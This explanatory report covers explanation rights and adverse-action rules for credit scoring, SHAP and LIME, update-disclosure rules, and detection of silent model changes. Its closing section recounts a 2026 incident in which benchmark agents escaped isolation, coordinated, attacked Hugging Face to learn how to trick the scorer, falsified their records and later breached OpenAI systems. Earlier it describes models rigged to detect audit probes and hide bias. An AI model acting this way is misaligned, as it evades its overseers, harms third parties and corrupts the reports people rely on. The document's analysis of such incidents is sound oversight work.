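The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply when an employee is involved. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, in which the same court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A bank is probably not exempt if its loan officer opens each file but almost always follows the score.

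### The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to request "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

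Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, conclude that Article 86 covers credit scoring and applies to more decisions than the GDPR. In their view, it applies whenever the way a deployer uses a system could substantially influence the outcome, even if a human makes the final choice. They also argue that a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way. New York employers could often avoid Local Law 144 with such a claim. However, *Transparency towards Stakeholders* interprets Article 86 as requiring the deployer to describe only the AI's role and the decision, not the logic behind it.

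It is unclear how useful this right is at present. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that this year's amendments did not change the dates of obligations they didn't specifically address. But the amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules for classifying credit-scoring systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that Article 86 does not cover its credit-scoring system before then. After that date, it could still invoke the grace period for systems already on the market. The bank refused application 7Q4M in April 2026, before Article 86 applied, so the applicant should rely on the GDPR.

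### Adverse-action notices in the United States

US lenders must send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score or of its internal standards. The bank's generic refusal would therefore fail in the United States too. But a lender doesn't have to tell applicants what would change the outcome or who reviewed the file.

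The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained in two circulars how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) covered the sample forms on which lenders tick common reasons for refusal. DS News reports the CFPB's position that lenders must give specific reasons even when a black-box model makes them hard to identify, and that they can't just tick a box if none of the listed reasons is accurate. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* adds that lenders remained responsible when someone else supplied the model.

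CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the duty but not the duty itself, which is statutory, so a lender would be unwise to treat it as permission to send vague notices. But a refused applicant's lawyer now has to argue from the statute and regulation themselves that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a vague notice.

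States may have little room to fill the gap. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has its own rules on adverse-action notices, mainly for refusals based on credit reports. A clause of the Act, quoted in the Federal Register (2025), bars states from imposing requirements on matters those rules cover.

### How SHAP and LIME estimate influence

Lenders are legally required to give reasons, but a complex model returns only a number. Banks often use software to estimate which inputs mattered. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It starts with a comparison applicant's score and replaces that person's details with the actual applicant's.

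Suppose the woman who filed application 7Q4M differs from a typical applicant in only two ways. Her repayments take 46% of her income instead of 30%, and she has been in her job for seven months instead of three years.

| Repayments | Time in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 650 |
| Hers | Typical | 625 |
| Typical | Hers | 640 |
| Hers | Hers | 612 |

If the software replaces the repayments first, the score falls by 25 points. If it replaces the time in job first, replacing the repayments then lowers the score by 28. SHAP averages the two drops and attributes 26.5 points to repayments. By the same method, it attributes 11.5 points to time in job. Together they account for the full 38-point difference between 650 and 612.

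With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. A model with 25 inputs has more than 33 million combinations, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees, but it needs access to the model's internals, so the vendor would have to share them or run the method for the bank.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each one to get a score. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the formula subtracts a lot for high repayments, LIME lists repayments as a main factor.

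### Explanations that misrepresent the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. SHAP and LIME can produce unfaithful explanations even when everyone is honest. LIME's simple formula may fit a complicated model badly, and running LIME again with a different random set of copies may produce different reasons. Both methods can also test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The model's outputs for such people reveal little about how it treats real ones.

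SHAP's answer also depends on which applicants the woman is compared with. If the bank compared her with people it had narrowly approved, many of whom also have heavy repayments, her short time in the job might become the main factor. Neither answer would be wrong, but a vendor could choose the comparison that made the refusal look most reasonable. Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable for settling disputes between a provider and the people it has refused.

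A provider can also deliberately design a model to deceive explanation software. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes models that discriminated on real cases but detected the artificial copies that the software creates and gave unbiased outputs for those. On a German credit dataset, the model discriminated by gender. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

An auditor can catch many false explanations by changing the facts and scoring the application again. If repayments were the main reason, lowering hers to 30% of her income should raise the score past 620, and in the example it reaches 640. The auditor should also change something that the bank's reply doesn't mention. If a different postcode added ten points, the bank would have left out a reason that could have changed the result. The altered applications should look like real ones, so that a model rigged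 to pass audits can't easily detect them.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to consider loan decisions. Participants who received explanations judged the information they got to be fairer, and those who could contest the decision judged the procedure to be fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. The bank should therefore not expect that telling applicants a loan officer oversees decisions will make up for the lack of an appeal.

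Feeling that a process is fair is different from being able to find what is wrong with it. Navita Goyal and colleagues' *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024) examined whether explanations help people detect a model's biases. Explanations helped people notice when a model directly used a characteristic such as sex, but not when it used another input closely related to that characteristic. They also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases. Telling participants about the relationship reduced the problem. Similarly, an applicant in group B who learns that her postcode counted against her would need to know how closely postcode tracks group membership. This is one reason to give the auditor approval rates by group.

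People may also be content with an explanation that contains no information. In a 2019 laboratory study, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people, in three groups, a prototype app that recommended food with real explanations, empty ones or none. People seemed to trust the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. A study this small is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to judge refusal letters by customer satisfaction.

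None of these studies followed real applicants through an appeal. The bank could collect that evidence by randomly assigning applicants to receive one of two lawful versions of its letter and comparing how many in each group found a genuine error.

### How templates turn into boilerplate

The bank refuses about 16,000 applications a year, or 64 every working day. Staff will choose phrases from a menu rather than write each letter from scratch, and lawyers who have approved a phrase will be reluctant to change it. Some repetition is fine, since people refused for the same reason should get similar letters. Repetition is a problem when the wording no longer depends on the case. A reviewer can look for several signs of this, though most can have an innocent cause.

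| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A few texts account for nearly all letters | Remove names and figures, then count the different texts | Many applicants have the same problem |
| The factor in the letter barely affects the score | Change it and score the application again with the same version | The factor matters only in combination with another |
| The known limits are the same for versions 1 and 2 | Compare the letters with the test results for each version | Both versions really do have the same limits |
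| The reason for secrecy matches no entry in the withholding register | Look up the entry | The register is out of date |
| Applicants follow the advice and fail again | Trace repeat applications | Something else in their finances got worse |
| Appeals almost never succeed | Have an outsider decide a sample again | The original decisions were sound |

Rescoring applications is the most informative check, because staff can vary the wording of their letters without making the stated reasons more accurate. The auditor doesn't need to test many, since if 5% of the bank's letters give a false main reason, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should choose the sample from the log, because the bank might otherwise offer its best letters.

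## Reporting changes to a model

In September 2026 the bank told the woman who filed application 7Q4M that she would have scored 621 with loan repayments of €1,000 a month. That was true of version 2 of the model. If the vendor releases version 3 before she applies again, she could cut her repayments to €1,000 and still score below 620, and the loan officer might be unable to tell her why.

Hatherley (2025) calls this problem update opacity in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. It occurs when even experts cannot explain why a model's current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. It also affects people who never understood the model. For example, a loan officer learns from experience which scores to doubt, but an update can make that experience misleading even if only the scores on her screen change.

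Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a rule for choosing which changes to a model to report. They reject a freeze on updates, because a model that never changes gradually stops fitting the people it scores. They also reject reporting every change or none. If a vendor notified loan officers of every change, from a patched software library to a new way of filling in missing incomes, they would soon stop reading the notices, including the one that mattered. If they received no notices, they would go on trusting habits they had formed on an older version.

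### Profile, levels and threshold

The organisation first draws up a profile, which pairs each quality it cares about with a way to measure it. Accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight are possible entries. It does this before release, as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. At any later time t, the measurements form a list

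m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t)).

A second function, L, sorts every possible list into a small number of levels, so the system's level at time t is L(m(t)). In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and there are three levels with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the system stays on the top level, but if it falls to 0.89, the system drops a level and the organisation has to respond, for example by restoring the old version or reassessing the system.

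Ferrario and Hatherley prefer steps to a smooth scale because small fluctuations on a smooth scale could trigger repeated reassessments. That argument is unconvincing for a system at a boundary, since an accuracy that moves back and forth between 0.899 and 0.901 crosses a step every time. The organisation could avoid this by acting only after two poor measurements in a row.

Most updates leave the system on the same level but may still upset its users' habits. For these, the rule is to disclose the update if

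Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where t₀ is the date of deployment, tᵢ is the date of the update, Δ is a measure of distance and ε is the disclosure threshold. The simplest distance adds up the absolute change in each measurement. The organisation sets ε low enough that people hear about a change before the system drops a level.

Measuring change from the version first deployed, rather than from the previous version, prevents a provider from making a large change in many small unreported steps. But once an update crosses the threshold, every later update also needs a notice, however trivial, until the distance falls back below the threshold. And if the provider restores the original version, the distance falls to zero and no notice is required, although staff may have spent months getting used to the newer version. A sensible fix is to also measure the distance from the version in use.

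### The stroke-triage example

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine software in an emergency department that reads brain scans and patient details and recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. After eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves a little and the system stays on the top level. But the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often than before.

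When the change crosses the threshold, doctors see a short banner in the triage software with the date of the update and a warning that transfer advice for patients over 75 may have changed. One tap opens a summary of the changes. The hospital's managers and auditors get a full record with the test results. The hospital has to acknowledge the disclosure, and the doctors have to receive it in a form they can use during a shift.

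Suppose that four days after the update, a junior doctor unaware of it wrongly keeps a patient under observation instead of sending them to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. Without a disclosure rule, the provider can show that the system met its requirements and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. With the rule, a reviewer has either an acknowledged notice or the provider's recorded decision that the update was too small to report, and can question that decision.

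The rule works here only if the profile includes transfer recommendations by age. A profile limited to overall accuracy would show a slight improvement, and the distance might never reach the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley are also too quick to conclude that doctors rely on the system appropriately once someone has acknowledged the notice. A tap on a banner at three in the morning shows only that the doctor received the notice, and a hospital could use it to shift the blame.

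### The rule applied to version 2

Suppose the bank compares version 2 with version 1 on three measures at the end of March 2026. It takes the accuracy figures from the vendor's tests, because it won't know for years which of the new borrowers will repay.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Approval gap between groups A and B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
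| Share of reviewed refusals that the bank overturned | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Sum | | | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the bank has to report the update. If it leaves out the approval gap, the sum is 0.03 and it reports nothing. Something close to this happened, because the head of credit risk had postponed the comparison by group until 30 June. The bank would also have reported nothing if it had included the gap but set the threshold at 0.07. Whoever picks the measures and the threshold therefore decides what people learn. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can settle these choices, and ask organisations to document their reasons.

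A plain sum also counts improvements. Version 2 made two things worse by a total of 0.05, which is not above the threshold, so the bank has to report it only because accuracy improved. Counting improvements makes some sense, because they can disturb habits too, but it would be odd for the gain in accuracy to decide whether the bank must report. Ferrario and Hatherley allow a formula that gives more weight to losses. If losses counted double, the total would be 0.11. The bank should not let gains cancel losses, since the total would then be 0.04 and the wider gap would go unreported.

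Chance can also inflate the sum, because absolute changes never cancel out. If the bank reviewed 500 refusals under each version, the rise from 4% to 6% is a difference of ten cases, which could easily be due to chance. The sample sizes worked out earlier for audits matter here too.

Averages can also hide changes to individual decisions. In the earlier sample-size example, version 2 reversed the decision for 5% of group A, but the group's approval rate stayed at 62% because as many people gained approval as lost it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures such reversals as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request. With 5% of group A and 7% of group B affected, that figure alone would exceed the bank's threshold. *RADE* adds that a reversal may be an improvement, so the figure is mainly useful for deciding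 which cases to review.

The safest time to agree on the measures, the weights and the threshold is before the vendor builds the next version, when nobody knows which choices would hide which changes. The bank could put them in the licence, ask its regulator to approve them, and treat any later change to them as reportable. Updates below the threshold would still go into the audit log.

### Legal triggers for a new assessment or report

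The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Recital 128, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It exempts systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

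The Act sets no numerical threshold for how much a change must reduce compliance. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject. For credit scoring, the vendor, as provider, carries out the assessment itself, so it would draw up its own list of planned changes. Once these duties apply to credit scoring in December 2027, a significant design change will also end the grace period for an existing system, which gives a vendor a strong motive to describe every update as minor.

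US medical device regulators take more control over the list of changes. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they plan to make to an AI-enabled device, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they expect. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. The guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, but a manufacturer who wants to avoid repeated applications has good reason to follow it.

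The bank could borrow the idea by agreeing a licence that lets the vendor retrain the model every quarter on new repayment records, provided that the inputs stay the same and the approval gap on the bank's own test applications stays below four percentage points. Any other change would need the bank's consent. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes similar "compatibility gates" for companies that use hosted language models. These gates automatically block an update that fails set standards until someone has reviewed it. Blocking an update doesn't help if the old version is no longer available, so the licence would also have to require the vendor to keep version 1 running until version 2 passed.

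California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially modified". Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must update a frontier model's report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must update the report before releasing the changed model.

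Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, complain that frameworks such as the AI Act and the code use words like "material" and "substantial" without making clear when a change requires disclosure. For companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model, the Commission offers a numerical threshold based on the computing power they use. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out that this threshold is only indicative, and that a modification can change a model's behaviour substantially with little computing power. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has discussed measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. That would be much closer to Ferrario and Hatherley's rule.

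Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require the provider to update its documentation.
- A change to any component around the model, such as a safety filter or the instructions it receives, would require an entry in a disclosure log within a fixed time.

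The component trigger is the hardest to manipulate, because a provider knows whether it has replaced a filter and doesn't have to choose how to measure the change. It would also produce the most entries. Auditors searching a log could manage that many, but a loan officer receiving them by email could not. A trigger based on fixed prompts can miss changes. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers may keep behaviour steady on the test prompts while it drifts elsewhere.

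### Update notices for the bank

Ferrario and Hatherley recommend that notices appear where people work and contain only what they need for their role. The bank could have sent such notices at the end of March.

| Role | Notice | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The credit score changed on 5 January. Reviewers now overturn more refusals. Take extra care with scores from 600 to 619, which you can override. | Confirms before opening the next file |
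| Risk officer | Version 2 is 0.06 from the baseline; the limit is 0.05. Approval gap up from 3 to 6 points, overturned refusals from 4% to 6%, accuracy from 90% to 91%. Decide by 15 April whether to suspend it. | Records a decision and reasons in the log |
| External auditor | Version 2 replaced version 1 on 5 January, so your report on version 1 does not cover current decisions. You can query both versions. Measurements and fingerprints attached. | States whether a new audit is necessary |
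| Regulator | Version 2 has crossed our disclosure threshold. We attach the measurements, the formula and the names of those who approved them. | Confirms receipt |
| Applicant | We changed our credit score on 5 January. Advice in our earlier letters may no longer apply. You can ask us to check it against the new version. | None |

The loan officer's notice leaves out the approval gap because she can't correct the gap one file at a time and might start adjusting her decisions by group, which would create a new form of discrimination. The risk officer, who can suspend the model, needs the full figures. A court expert would receive the notices for the version that made the disputed decision.

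The vendor also needs a notice, because only the bank knows how often it overturns refusals. Without one, the vendor might build version 3 unaware that version 2 had caused trouble.

### What providers disclose now

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their models and seven companies that host models for others. They asked 29 questions about matters such as versions, changelogs and the retirement of old models. The developers scored 44% on average. The overall pattern is clear, but small differences between companies mean little because one person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence.

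All nine developers label their versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general model name currently points to. Over nineteen months, the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases. Eight developers keep a changelog, mainly for launches and prices, and two of the nine flag changes relevant to safety. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their queries is the one in the published safety evaluation. The technology to do this exists, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available.

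Contracts offer little assurance that a company will report changes to its model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the terms and documentation of six companies and found no contract that promised a stable model or advance notice of changes. The stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a company's policy with its practice, the company gave less notice than its policy stated. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its changelog, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the announcement.

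Facchini also tested whether an audit stays valid when the model's name doesn't change. In September 2025 and again a year later, GPT-4.1 decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university. Each round used 5,400 requests, and the prompts were byte-for-byte the same in both. Taken together, the nine measured effects of gender, origin and education differed between the two years (p = 0.005). In the stricter analysis, which treats each founder's name as one observation, no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. For example, the advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, but that could be chance.

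This is moderate evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. The first round did not record which model actually answered, and Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it runs. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output.

A provider may not know about a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. A duty to report changes would not have produced a notice in time.

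### Detecting unreported changes from outside

To check whether a language model has changed, an outsider has to compare the distributions of its answers from two periods. Comparing two single answers to the same question isn't enough, because these models usually pick each token, a word or part of one, at random according to calculated probabilities, so an unchanged model can give different answers.

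*Test Before You Deploy* cites a well-known comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023, in which the share of its generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The paper describes this as a drop without any version change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison was between explicitly different versions. The comparison shows that an update can break a customer's software, but not that this update was secret.

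Chauvin and colleagues' own method uses the log-probabilities that some interfaces return, which are the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this many times in each period. The distance between the periods is

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens the interface returned, and ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. Even these values fluctuate on an unchanged model, partly because the provider processes different customers' requests together. To see whether S is unusually large, the tester shuffles all the replies into two random groups, recalculates S and repeats this many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

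In laboratory tests, this method could detect a model that had received a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a set of algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial interfaces for more than four months. Using a cautious rule that flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, they found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so customers evidently can't rely on published weights to know what a hosting company is running.

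Only 23% of the interfaces the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such interfaces, returned log-probabilities. The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. For example, a model might answer "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, and a tiny change to its weights can make it answer "blue" every time. An unchanged model would still give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the researchers used five such prompts where they could find them. An unchanged model would repeat itself on all five in only about one in a thousand checks.

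The three methods test for slightly different things. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for a provider that secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The software scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. An honest provider's settings tend to make all replies a little more or less surprising, so the software first corrects for this, then counts the replies that still look as if they came from another model.

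| Study | What the tester needs | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Log-probabilities | 189 interfaces, hourly, over four months | 37 suspected changes |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Text of replies | 53 interfaces, daily, 23 days | 8 changes |
| Mei and colleagues | Text of replies and the advertised model's weights | 200 replies per audit, with 10% from another model | Caught at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

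Nobody knows how many of the changes in the first two studies were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. In the later study, a public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

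Mei and colleagues had better evidence on false alarms, because they tested 26 interfaces that appeared to serve the advertised model and wrongly flagged each one in at most 7% of audits. But their method rarely detected the swap that matters most here, in which the previous release of the same model supplies some of the answers. In tests with ordinary long replies, using the previous release from the developer's own platform, they caught the swap at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. The method also requires the weights, so it can't help with a model whose vendor withholds them.

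Providers can make such tests harder. A provider could recognise the letter "x" as a test and return a stored reply. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though not on OpenAI's own interface. Chauvin and colleagues do not suggest that this was the purpose. Terms of service can be another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could deter independent testers, and they propose a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest.

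These tests are also far more sensitive than a disclosure rule should be. A new graphics processor or a new policy on refusals can trigger either test, and neither shows which change occurred or whether it matters. Auditors can best use them as an inexpensive signal for when to repeat the measurements in the profile.

The bank has an easier task, because a credit-scoring model should give the same application the same score every time. The bank can resubmit old applications every week, as the auditor does to check for a switched model. If an update changes the scores of one applicant in 100, a random sample of 300 old applications has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected applicant. If the update affects one in 1,000, the bank would need about 3,000 applications for the same chance. If every score came with a zero-knowledge proof, the bank would notice new weights on the first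 application.

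## Investigating an incident with partial access

Audits and update notices deal with a system in ordinary use. After something goes wrong, outsiders need to reconstruct what happened, usually from evidence held by the company responsible. In August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published such an investigation into OpenAI. The incident did not involve credit scoring, but the investigators described the terms of their investigation in unusual detail, and a bank could reuse or improve most of them.

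### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It switched off the usual filters against cyberattacks and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

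### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the evidence with OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

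OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

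OpenAI asked for the last question, and the others resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. Everything else was out of scope, including how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, whether its safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated and whether its planned fixes would help. The dates also excluded two related events. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

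### What the investigators established

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Their instructions allowed only one method of solving each task, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that this method cannot work for 30–40% of the targets. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI first said the agents had thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents had, days earlier, worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some agents had also falsified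 parts of their own activity records, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit.

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more on request. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then assembled 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators linked all but one to an agent in the larger set. The true share of messages that could be linked might still be as low as about 95%, so the larger set probably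 left out few of the agents that wrote messages.

Any investigator could repeat this test with few resources, but it depends on a complete list of messages. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting messages, but could not rule it out.

The analysis is a weaker point because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, most of which were extremely long. It wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, missed data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would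 have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

### Redactions and incentives

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each redaction. Readers can see, for example, that OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest.

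A redaction statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let the investigators describe it, they could have warned readers there. A withholding register is more informative because it gives a reason for each item, but the vendor writes it, whereas the redaction statement comes from investigators who have seen the missing material. The statement's main limitation is that it covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, so it would not have to mention a cut that mattered only to a question they excluded, such as how well OpenAI had supervised its tests.

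METR disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admitted that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages it affected. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone over several drafts, and published its own report on the same day.

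### Early entry on the company's terms

The best argument for the arrangement is speed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on Planned Obsolescence that they began a week before OpenAI revealed important details at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI was still investigating, so they could question staff working on the case and ask for data while the company was collecting it. They received unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

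OpenAI also responded when the investigators found gaps. In early August it declined to assemble a fuller set of transcripts because this would take too long, and the investigators agreed to go ahead if they could describe the limitation. After they wrote that most of the relevant activity might be missing, OpenAI confirmed the problem and produced the fuller set. The prospect of that sentence being published may have helped, which is a good reason to protect an investigator's right to describe what is missing.

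Critics object that the company controlled too much. Goyal and colleagues point out that this was the only external investigation, and that its three investigators had six days and a fixed list of questions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures. He also thought it was still unclear what the company had known and when.

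The investigators' own timeline supports Calvin's complaint. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage at OpenAI, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it replaced the affected system, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board running. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so whether someone should have stopped the restart was outside their scope. On this point the public has only OpenAI's assessment of itself. Forlini reports that the company concedes in its 37-page account that, with hindsight, early signals could have led it to act sooner.

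The terms therefore suited an inquiry into the agents much better than one into the company. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, and he can legally demand documents that OpenAI might not volunteer.

### What METR had asked for, and what air-accident investigators get

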